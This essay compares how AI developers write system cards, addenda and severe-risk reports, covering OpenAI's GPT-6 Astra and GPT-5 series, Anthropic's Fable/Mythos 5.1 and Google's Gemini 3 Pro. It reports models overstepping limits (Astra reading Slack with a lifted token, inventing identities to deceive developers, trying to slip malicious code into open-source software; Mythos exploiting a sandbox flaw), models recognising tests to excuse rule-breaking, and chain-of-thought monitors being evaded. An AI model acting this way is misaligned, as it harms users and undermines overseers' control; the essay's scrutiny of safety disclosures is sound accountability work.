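OpenAI gave the term its current meaning. Its first system card was possibly the one for the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, according to Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) reported "the work done to prepare DALL·E 3 for deployment", which included attacks by outside experts, tests for the main risks and steps to reduce them. It credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and listed protections outside the image model, such as a classifier that checks users' prompts. The protections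 in OpenAI's card for its video generator, *Sora 2*, included limiting initial invitations and restricting uploads of images showing realistic people. These cards still covered a whole product, but they were mainly about whether it was safe to release.

### The GPT-6 Astra card in order

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with ten main sections, and added appendices later. The card opens with a safety overview of seven points. In four of them, OpenAI reports that Astra behaves more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model it uses for comparison. The other three cover Astra's hacking ability, a new monitoring system and one setback.

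The section on training is very short. OpenAI writes that it used "diverse datasets", filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and trained the model to reason before answering.

The next section covers use inside OpenAI, which had tightened its controls after what it calls the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, earlier models misbehaved seriously while working on difficult hacking problems. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored every session in which the model used tools, and set the monitor to alert people who could stop the work. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

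For its tests of harmful requests, OpenAI chose examples from real conversations that its existing models had not handled well. It warns that the error rates therefore don't apply to ordinary use. Separate tests cover users under 18, on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges.

For the robustness section, OpenAI had other AI models write jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts on high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap exaggerates Astra's progress because the prompts targeted older models, but the unfamiliar attacker makes Astra's own score more convincing.

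In the health section, OpenAI scores answers to medical questions and takes off points for length, because a long answer has more chances to meet the grading criteria. On the test designed for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 after the same adjustment. A short section on factual errors follows.

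The alignment section reports tests of whether Astra breaks restrictions or deceives users without being told to. The largest is a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete it. Another model imitated the software tools and could run code in a rebuilt copy of the workspace. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI gave a judge model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

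A monitor then rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra at that level 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%). Neither received a level 4 flag, which would mean the action was part of a broader misaligned plan. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although the user had not clearly allowed this.

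There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The first is that Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. OpenAI checked whether this explained the difference by excluding every task where either model voiced such a suspicion, and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. The second reason is harder to rule out. The monitor judged misbehavior by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and OpenAI reports in the following section, on monitorability, that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehavior.

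The last main section applies OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, starting with biology. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print, and OpenAI set the threshold at the experts' score of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many questions. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, the score rises to 90%. OpenAI published both scores and used the higher one because a model may refuse questions it could answer correctly.

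To test hacking, staff told Astra to attack a widely used web browser and gave it no expert hints. After 29 hours the model could run code outside the browser's protective sandbox, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defenses. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated the model Critical. The section ends with a long account of the safeguards, from filters to customer vetting.

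### Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated two days earlier. It covers many of the same subjects but arranges them differently, and it includes several that OpenAI left out.

| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Seven numbered points | Four pages, one or more paragraphs per subject |
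| Severe risks | Last main section | First section after the introduction |
| Use by the developer's staff | Separate section near the start | Monitoring results in the alignment section |
| Hidden reasoning and covert actions | Mainly in a separate section | Part of the alignment section |
| Political bias and elections | No section | Separate tests |
| Model welfare | No section | 27 pages |
| General ability | No section, though some tests of health, hacking and AI research | 40 pages |

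Anthropic's executive summary has more bad news than OpenAI's overview. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models. It was slightly less aligned overall than Claude Opus 5, and less honest under pressure. During outside testing, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to access, an incident Anthropic rated low-severity.

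The summary also gives the main risk judgments. In July, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, because of the incidents covered in its August Risk Report. Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached it. A model reaches the second if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has not reached the second.

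The full card lets a reader question that second judgment. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with language-model experts to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably distinguish the two groups' work, and the best generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

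This looks like evidence that the model can replace rare expertise, but five teams are too few to settle the matter, and the task was defensive. Anthropic also had experts rate how much the model could help with an attack, and none of them put it at the level of a world-leading specialist. They found that it rarely had new ideas and sometimes guessed at important quantities, and usually only knowledgeable users caught these errors. A biologist might weigh these findings differently than Anthropic did.

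The section on model welfare has no counterpart in the Astra card. Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, tested which tasks it preferred and looked for signs of distress during training. The model described its situation in mildly positive terms, but often added that training might have taught it to answer that way. The welfare section covers possible harm to the model, and the next 40 pages are mostly about how well the model works. Together they fill nearly a third of the roughly 210-page document, so the document's length is a poor guide to how much Anthropic tells the public about danger.

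### Tests of the model and tests of the product

Many of the main results in the Astra card don't apply to the product people use, though the name "system card" suggests they do. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests, jailbreaks and obedience to restrictions without the safeguards that surround the model in normal use. It had a good reason to do this, because if a filter fails, only the model's own behavior remains. But a reader can't work out the safety of the whole product from tests of its parts.

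Suppose a model answers 2% of dangerous requests and a filter misses 5% of dangerous answers. If the failures are unrelated, 0.1% of the requests succeed (0.02 × 0.05). If the same prompts defeat both, as many as 2% could succeed. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers that filter its answers to make shared failures less likely, but only a test of both together can show whether that worked.

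The Astra card includes some tests of the model and its safeguards together. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the model with safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tradeoff was that Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Four private companies also attacked the protected model, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

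Another test shows how much a single layer can matter. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with confusing permissions and counted bad outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases. It then repeated the test with a policy telling the model when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, the newer model. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times Astra's with it. The second comparison is the one that matters to most users, because customers get the policy by default.

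Protection can also vary between products that use the same model, which programmers would not find out from a document about the model alone. OpenAI's new monitor watches for misaligned actions by Astra and can pause a conversation. It doesn't cover the Chat Completions API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for programmers, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, the monitor can't automatically stop requests that arrive without a lasting conversation identifier.

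Anthropic's card is an even clearer case, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and blocks risky tasks in biology and hacking. Mythos allows more of them, and only vetted users have direct access, but any customer with an enterprise account can use it indirectly through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws. A card based only on the model's weights would treat these three products as one.

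Anthropic says it notes which version it used for each test. It ran its severe-risk tests mainly on Mythos or on an earlier version without safety training, to see what the model could do. Its description of Mythos is inconsistent. Anthropic writes in the executive summary that Mythos has "more permissive safeguards", but in the introduction that it "has no safeguards". The second description probably means that Anthropic tested the model without filters. A reader who wants to know what vetted customers can do needs the first.

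*Security beyond model introducing AI system cards*, from the software company Red Hat, proposes a stricter standard that calls for architecture diagrams, a list of the models in the system, data sources, test results and a log of safety fixes. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Red Hat researchers Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, also proposes giving each AI safety hazard an identifier, much as security researchers number software flaws. The Astra card has many test results, but its safeguards section has no diagram, and its change log mostly records edits to the document. OpenAI calls the safeguards section a public summary of an internal report, and left out details that might help attackers. In 2022, Meta's researchers anticipated this conflict between openness and security and suggested giving different readers different levels of detail.

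### Length and summaries

Long cards can hide important findings because few people will read that far. In *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (November 2025), the blogger dave.engineer complained that marketing materials "only scratch the surface" and turned to the 150-page card for more. Even thezvi, who reads the cards closely, called Anthropic's "giant doorstops" in *GPT 5.5*, although he also found OpenAI's shorter card for GPT 5.5 "stingy".

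Developers usually deal with a long system card by adding a summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts the seven opening points of the Astra card on a separate page, which a journalist can read in a few minutes. This worked well for the decline in monitorability. OpenAI made it the fifth point, explained that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to, and said it took the trend seriously. A day later, Gonzales (2026) opened *GPT-6 Astra* with the same problem.

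In the overview, OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope", and cites the simulation of coding tasks. The full card adds evidence from OpenAI's own test, which used very hard hacking problems with an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

UK AISI, the British government's AI safety testers, then tried a similar situation and got a worse result. They gave Astra hard security challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra acted out of scope in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it still acted out of scope in 2 of 500 runs. Its actions across the tests included inventing identities to deceive developers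 and trying to slip malicious code into open-source software.

The safety overview mentions none of this. OpenAI might reply that the result is hard to interpret, since Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, and UK AISI says it doesn't yet know how much that affected the model's actions. The test also didn't directly compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't disprove the claim that Astra is better. But the favorable evidence in the overview also came from a simulation, and Astra sometimes suspected that it was a test. The overview in the full card now mentions that such suspicions limit what the results can show, but the September 3 version of the separate page does not.

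Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* describes system cards as documents in which developers turn test evidence into public language. When developers summarize a card, they choose again what to include. Someone who read only OpenAI's summary would learn about the monitoring problem but not about the outside test that most directly complicates the company's claim about authorized scope. Anthropic's executive summary included the sandbox incident that its outside tester had seen. OpenAI could have added the British result to its third point in one sentence.

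## Addenda, updates and appendices for later versions

A card as long as the one for GPT-6 Astra takes a lot of work, and OpenAI often releases another version within weeks. For most of these later versions, it publishes a shorter document that relies on an earlier card. OpenAI may title this document an addendum, an update or even a system card. Sometimes it adds an appendix to the old card instead.

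### How an addendum works

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is four pages long and came out on November 12, 2025, three months after the GPT-5 card. It does four things:

1. It names a base document. OpenAI writes that the safeguards for the new models are "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 card, and doesn't describe them again.
2. It explains what changed. GPT-5.1 Instant was more conversational and could decide when to reason before answering. GPT-5.1 Thinking matched its reasoning time more closely to each question.
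3. It reports some new tests, covering 13 categories of disallowed content, jailbreaks and harmful requests that include images.
4. It carries over the rest. Severe risks get one paragraph, which refers readers to the GPT-5 card for the assessment.

OpenAI reached the severe-risk conclusions in that paragraph in different ways. For biological and chemical weapons, it continued to treat the model as High, like GPT-5, and kept the same safeguards. This carried-over conclusion rests on tests of the older model. For hacking and AI self-improvement, OpenAI tested near-final versions of GPT-5.1 and concluded that they had no plausible chance of reaching High. It doesn't name these new tests or give any scores, so outsiders can't check them any better than they can check a carried-over conclusion.

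Carrying over a High rating from an earlier model is fairly safe, because if the new model is weaker, the developer only ends up with some unnecessary safeguards. It is riskier to carry over a low rating, because the developer may then release a more dangerous model without the protections it needs.

On the new behavior scores, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking in 10 of the 13 categories, although OpenAI's summary calls the safety performance of both new models "comparable" to that of their predecessors. Some of the drops were tiny, and OpenAI gives no margins of error. On these deliberately hard conversations, the share of disallowed answers rose from 18.5% to 25.3% for harassment and from 4.7% to 9.9% for sexual content involving minors. It also rose from 2.1% to 5.0% for self-harm instructions, a change OpenAI doesn't discuss. The biggest improvement was in mental health,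 where failures fell from 53.4% to 31.6%.

OpenAI also compared the old and new models in small trials with real users. On emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the prepared conversations but better in the trials. OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the trial result. The prepared conversations are close to a worst case, so both results may be right.

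### A changed product with the same name

OpenAI has also written an addendum for an update that didn't change the model's name. On October 3, 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), subtitled "Sensitive Conversations", published results for the new version on October 27, after people had been using it for more than three weeks.

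The addendum introduced two tests, which OpenAI ran on both the August and October versions of the model. In the test of conversations where the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% for the August version to 92.6% for the October one. In the test of emotional reliance, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

In August, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that it was working on better benchmarks for emotional distress, but it didn't yet have the mental health tests whose results it published in October. Those results showed readers for the first time that the August version had given disallowed answers in nearly three quarters of the test cases, which were deliberately hard.

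The three-page addendum has no section on severe risks, but it reports a small setback on a test of factual questions, where the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

Scores from successive addenda aren't always comparable. The GPT-5.1 addendum, published sixteen days after the October one, gave new results for the same August version. Its score on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 68.8%. On a jailbreak test called StrongReject, it had scored between 92.6% and 96.7% in each of four categories in October, but in November OpenAI gave it a single score of 68.3%. No average of the October figures could be that low, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts or the grading. It had warned that the two mental health tests might evolve, but it didn't explain the change to StrongReject. GPT-5.1 Instant's score of 97.6% is therefore almost no improvement on the October figures, but a large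 one on the November figure.

### Following the references from GPT-5.2-Codex

An addendum can also rely on a document that relies on an older one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 adapted for long programming tasks. The addendum supplements *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which OpenAI published a week earlier to cover GPT-5.2. In that update, OpenAI describes its approach to safeguards as largely the same as in the documents for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

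| Document | Date | What is new | What it leaves to earlier documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex addendum | December 18, 2025 | Ratings for hacking and AI self-improvement; safeguards for a coding agent | The biology safeguards shared with other GPT-5 models |
| GPT-5.2 update | December 11, 2025 | Scores for GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking | Most of the account of safeguards |
| GPT-5.1 addendum | November 12, 2025 | Behavior scores; tests of hacking and AI self-improvement, without figures | Safeguards; the severe-risk assessment |
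| Sensitive-conversations addendum | October 27, 2025 | Two mental health tests, with other behavior scores | Details on made-up answers; severe risks |
| GPT-5 card | August 7, 2025 | The original assessment and safeguards | |

Suppose a customer wants to know what prevents people from using GPT-5.2-Codex to develop a biological weapon. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology "like other recent models" and applies the safeguards it uses for the rest of the GPT-5 family. To find a description of those safeguards, the customer has to go back to the GPT-5.2 update, which refers to the GPT-5.1 addendum and the GPT-5 card. The addendum also refers to the GPT-5 card. OpenAI used the phrase "largely the same" for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and didn't list the differences in either introduction. The GPT-5 card from August may still accurately describe the safeguards in December, but the customer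 can't confirm this from the references.

The hacking rating is better supported because OpenAI assessed the new model. It judged GPT-5.2-Codex very capable but still below High, and expected its models to cross that threshold soon. In November, 36 days earlier, it had seen no plausible chance of GPT-5.1 reaching High. The two judgments don't contradict each other, because GPT-5.2-Codex is a specialized programming model. But if OpenAI had reused its November conclusion, readers would have had no warning that its models were getting close to High. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity.

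### The GPT-6 documents, September to November 2026

OpenAI published the GPT-6 documents even closer together. Between the Astra card and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the next full card in the main series, it released several kinds of shorter document.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra System Card | The new flagship model |
| September 22 | Appendix to the Astra card | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models |
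| September 29 | Appendix to the Astra card | "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra |
| October 7 | October 2026 update | The versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for ordinary chats in ChatGPT |
| October 26 | Addendum to the Astra card | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| October 29 | Addendum to the "GPT-6 Luna System Card" | A further update to Luna |
| October 30 | GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum | A model for research in the life sciences |
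| November 17 | GPT-6.2 System Card | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

On September 3, the Astra card covered one model. By the end of the month, appendices had added two other models and a new product, but the card kept the same title and publication date.

Choosing a base document is not always simple. GPT-6.1 Terra succeeds GPT-5.6 Terra, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* explains, but its addendum belongs to the card for Astra, a larger and more expensive model. A customer upgrading from the old Terra also has to consult the July card for GPT-5.6. The title of the October 29 addendum refers to a "GPT-6 Luna System Card", although OpenAI had introduced Luna's safety information in an appendix to the Astra card and then published the October update. Readers can't tell from the title alone which of these is the base document.

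Readers also can't tell from the label what a document contains. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has eight tests of biological and chemical capability, including ones on troubleshooting virology experiments, predicting protein function and how coronaviruses enter cells. It also has sections on safeguards and on the other two areas of severe risk, hacking and AI self-improvement.

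OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October update, is mostly about behavior. Its headings include mental health, made-up answers, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. It also includes some results on severe risks, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. GPT-6 Sol safely handled 98.0% of prompts about serious biological or chemical threats, compared with 95.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, GPT-6 Sol scored 82.62% and Luna 44.66%, an important difference that their cybersecurity ratings don't show, because OpenAI rated both models High.

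Earlier titles are just as confusing. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers the previous life-sciences model, which OpenAI built by training GPT-5.5 further. OpenAI left out test results from other fields because it considered the model comparable to GPT-5.5 in those fields. Despite the title, its contents are those of an addendum to the GPT-5.5 card. Titles for the Codex models also alternated between the two labels. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' published documents, lists addenda for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex but system cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex.

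### Lower scores for teenagers in October

OpenAI published its first dedicated tests for users under 18 in an addendum, the August update to GPT-5.6. In that update, it ran behavior tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and capability tests at the highest. A month later, OpenAI reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for teenagers.

The October versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did significantly worse than their GPT-5.6 counterparts on age-restricted material, sexual content and emotional reliance in the tests for under-18s, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, a Chinese report on the 24-page update. Luna, the model OpenAI gives to free ChatGPT users, also got worse on gore. Its score for emotional reliance fell from 0.927 to 0.734, which means its failure rate on these hard cases rose from about 7% to 27%.

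Some of the general tests also showed declines:

| General test | Model | GPT-5.6 version | October GPT-6 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Sol | 0.934 | 0.896 |
| Self-harm | Luna | 0.932 | 0.901 |
| Gore | Luna | 0.867 | 0.812 |
| Sexual content | Luna | 0.971 | 0.899 |

OpenAI explained that the new models were more willing to answer informational questions on sensitive subjects. Its reviewers found that most of the violations were not very serious, and it added classifiers to block harmful answers to minors. These rates, too, come from hard cases, not ordinary use. OpenAI's explanation makes sense for gore and sexual content, where a factual answer may cross a line. It is less convincing for emotional reliance, because a model can encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it without giving any information.

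Other results improved. GPT-6 Sol got around restrictions on its access in 28% of test runs, down from 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Luna's rate fell from 27% to 15.9%. OpenAI warned that the models increasingly recognized tests and sometimes cited the artificial setting to justify breaking the rules. Both October models also resisted long jailbreak attempts better than GPT-5.6 Sol. They did slightly worse against these attempts than the September versions of GPT-6, though the margins of error mostly overlapped.

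The results for teenagers are a good reason to test each version separately. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company had trained the September versions of Sol and Luna "with similar methods as GPT-6 Astra". A reader who applied Astra's scores to these smaller models would have expected them to be safer for teenagers in every category. The October update corrected that impression in a document roughly a tenth the length of Anthropic's September card.

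### Revisions after publication

A developer can also edit a card without publishing a new document. The change log at the top of the Astra card had six entries by September 29. Some of them affect how a reader should interpret the results:

- On September 9, OpenAI explained which alignment tests it had built after training the model. It added that a lack of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in every setting.
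- On the same day, it revised the section about models that reason about how they will be graded. It added examples and removed a chart comparing results, which it thought might confuse readers.
- On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, because it had set up the original tests incorrectly.
- That day it also noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

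Gonzales's article on Astra appeared a day after the card, before any of these changes. Later readers can use the log to see why an early article might not match the current text, but it doesn't include the old HealthBench scores or indicate whether they were too high or too low. SpaceXAI left out the same information when it corrected the Grok 4.6 card.

Scores for older models can also change. In the Astra card, OpenAI says its comparison figures may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. The column for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore describe a different version from the one in the July card. This makes sense for comparing Astra with the model people were using in September, but it makes one model's scores harder to follow over time.

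OpenAI amended its GPT-5.5 card within a day of the model's release, and the card's web page changed again months later. ConductAtlas (2026) detected a difference on September 4 and reported that OpenAI had revised the card. The change it recorded was in the related links, where OpenAI had replaced links to an account of the Hugging Face incident and a post about data retention with a link to the Astra safety overview. Outside monitoring can reveal changes that a developer doesn't announce, but someone still has to compare the versions to find out whether a change matters.

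When a developer doesn't log its edits, a reader can't tell what the company knew, or was willing to disclose, on the day it released the model. A critic who quoted a since-deleted sentence may seem to have invented it. Readers may not know that a corrected error ever existed, and they can't judge how careful the original testing was. Two researchers comparing cards may cite the same title and date but have read different figures. A dated log with the old and new values would prevent most of these problems and would take the developer a few minutes per edit.

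In May 2025, OpenAI launched a safety evaluations hub, a different way to keep safety information current. It published results on harmful content, jailbreaks, made-up answers and obedience to instructions. System cards gave results at launch, while OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically, as Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported. The hub put several models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, on one web page, which made them easier to compare. But it included only some of OpenAI's tests, and the company chose which ones. It could not replace an addendum, which can explain what changed in the product and why a score moved.

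### When small changes add up

Frequent releases make short documents necessary. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in late September and, according to 钛媒体's *GPT-6.1 Terra发布，评论区：拉完了*, GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes that model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol. The October version for ChatGPT followed eight days later, despite its lower version number, and GPT-6.2 Sol came in November, making four versions of Sol in about eight weeks. If OpenAI had to write 200 pages about each one, it would probably either delay useful improvements, including safety improvements, or fill the pages with copied text.

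Copied text also makes new results harder to find. Readers of a full card for GPT-5.1 would have had to search for the few results that differed from GPT-5's. The addendum, published on the day of release, presented them in four pages. That is a reasonable amount of documentation for a small change to a model's tone.

The danger is that small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer releases five versions, and each scores two percentage points lower than the last on a safety test. The developer could truthfully call every version comparable to its predecessor, but the fifth would score ten points below the model described in the full card. Capabilities can drift in the same way. If each version is slightly better at hacking than the one before, the original assessment becomes steadily less relevant.

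In August 2025, Anthropic published an addendum to the Claude Opus 4 system card to cover Claude Opus 4.1. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. Either of two changes triggered this requirement: a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 had reached neither threshold, so the policy didn't require new severe-risk tests, but it ran some anyway.

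Anthropic's rule compared the new model with the last fully assessed one, so a developer couldn't reset the baseline with every release. Its time limit also meant that improvements too small to notice individually would eventually lead to a full assessment. The rule made Anthropic's decision easier to question, but the company still had to judge for itself how much more capable Opus 4.1 was. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI carries over the assessment of GPT-5 without stating how much a model could change before it would need a new assessment.

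A new full card also lets a developer address questions that the old card didn't cover. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several biology tests that he hadn't seen before. For one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Another, by Sequitur Research, tested how much of a multi-week laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone in a simulation. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for that test.

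OpenAI also gave two leading experts in pandemic science access to a version of the model without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to test whether it would suggest new biological threats to someone without specialist knowledge, a question that rerunning the tests from an older card would not have answered. They found that the model struggled to combine known ideas creatively.

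Even a short addendum could show gradual change more clearly by comparing the new model with more than one earlier version. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with both the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant. On mental health, the new model failed 11.7% of the hard cases, compared with 74.9% for the August version and 5.6% for the October one. Readers need both earlier figures to see that the failure rate fell sharply after August and then rose again after October. Adding a column for the model in the base document takes up very little space. The addendum has no such comparison for hacking because OpenAI published no scores for GPT-5.1's hacking tests.

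## Separate reports on severe risks

In November 2025, Google published a 25-page report on the severe risks of a single model. That same month, OpenAI left the hacking scores out of its GPT-5.1 addendum. OpenAI publishes its information about such risks in each model's card or addendum, while Google, Anthropic and Meta have each arranged the material differently.

Google DeepMind has the simplest rule. It puts full results and mitigation plans in the report and summaries in the card. Gemini 3 Pro has both documents, so readers can compare them.

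### Gemini 3 Pro on cybersecurity

The Gemini 3 Pro card is eight pages long, and its last page covers severe risks in a table with five rows. The framework report contains the same table, word for word, and then explains each row.

On cybersecurity, Google writes in the card that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in version 1 of its "key skills" benchmark and none of the 13 in version 2. The model met the alert threshold but did not reach the critical level. Google doesn't explain in the card how the two sets of challenges differ, although its conclusion depends on the difference.

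| Element | Model card | Framework report |
|---|---|---|
| Critical level | Its name, "Uplift Level 1" | A definition: enough help with major attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Choice of tests | The benchmark's name | Four skills, based on a study of real attacks |
| Version 1 | 11 of 12 hard challenges solved | Separate tasks at a professional level; Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 |
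| Version 2 | 0 of 13 solved | Complete attacks with several stages; preliminary results |
| Scoring | Nothing | 75 attempts per challenge, with one success enough |
| Outside testers | Nothing | A short account of their findings, without names or scores |
| Safeguards | A general list for all risks | Types of filter and training, and rules for what the model may answer |

For the report, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and worms. It divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. Based on this work, Google DeepMind chose four skills to test: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden.

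A version 1 challenge covers one difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. In version 2, the model has to carry out a whole attack, which might involve scouting a network, breaking into one machine, mapping what it can reach from there and breaking into another. Google argues that Gemini 3 Pro remains below the critical level because it can do many of the separate steps but can't yet combine them. These 13 challenges were new, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero isn't comparable with the 3 out of 13 that Google reported earlier for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

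The scoring rule counts a challenge as solved if any one attempt succeeds, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts. Even a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge about 53% of the time (1 − 0.99^75). The rule is a sensible way to test for danger, because a real attacker can also keep trying. It also makes the score of zero on version 2 more reassuring, if Google allowed as many attempts there.

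Google also discloses that the model solved two of the 11 challenges by an unintended shortcut. Its experts read the transcripts and counted both because they decided that the model could probably have solved them the intended way. A reader who disagrees can use nine instead, but couldn't work that out from the card, which gives only the total.

This much detail also lets readers find weak points. Google warns that Gemini 3 Pro had more attempts, longer step limits and better tools than earlier models, which makes the scores hard to compare. But the appendix lists 100 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the warning seems to be wrong about attempts, at least for these two models. The appendix also gives the older models' limit of 40 steps but not Gemini 3 Pro's limit.

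A more serious problem is that an outsider can't fully follow how the scores led to the conclusion. Google writes that AI could make attacks cheaper through "full or partial automation" of the four skills. A model that completes three stages of a four-stage attack and then gets stuck scores zero on that challenge, yet it could save a human attacker a lot of work. The report doesn't give partial scores, the estimated savings, or how many version 2 challenges a model would have to solve to reach the critical level. Cybersecurity experts made the final decision after reviewing the results.

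The outside testers used realistic attack scenarios. They found the model faster than people at some well-defined jobs, such as basic reverse engineering, but weaker on hard tasks. Google's security team judged that this matched the internal results. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog gave Google credit for publishing safety results at launch this time, but saw no reason to keep the testers anonymous, arguing that named testers could at least confirm Google's basic account on the day of release.

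### Findings missing from the card

For cybersecurity, the card gives the main scores and the report explains them. In other areas, the report includes findings that someone who read only the card would not expect.

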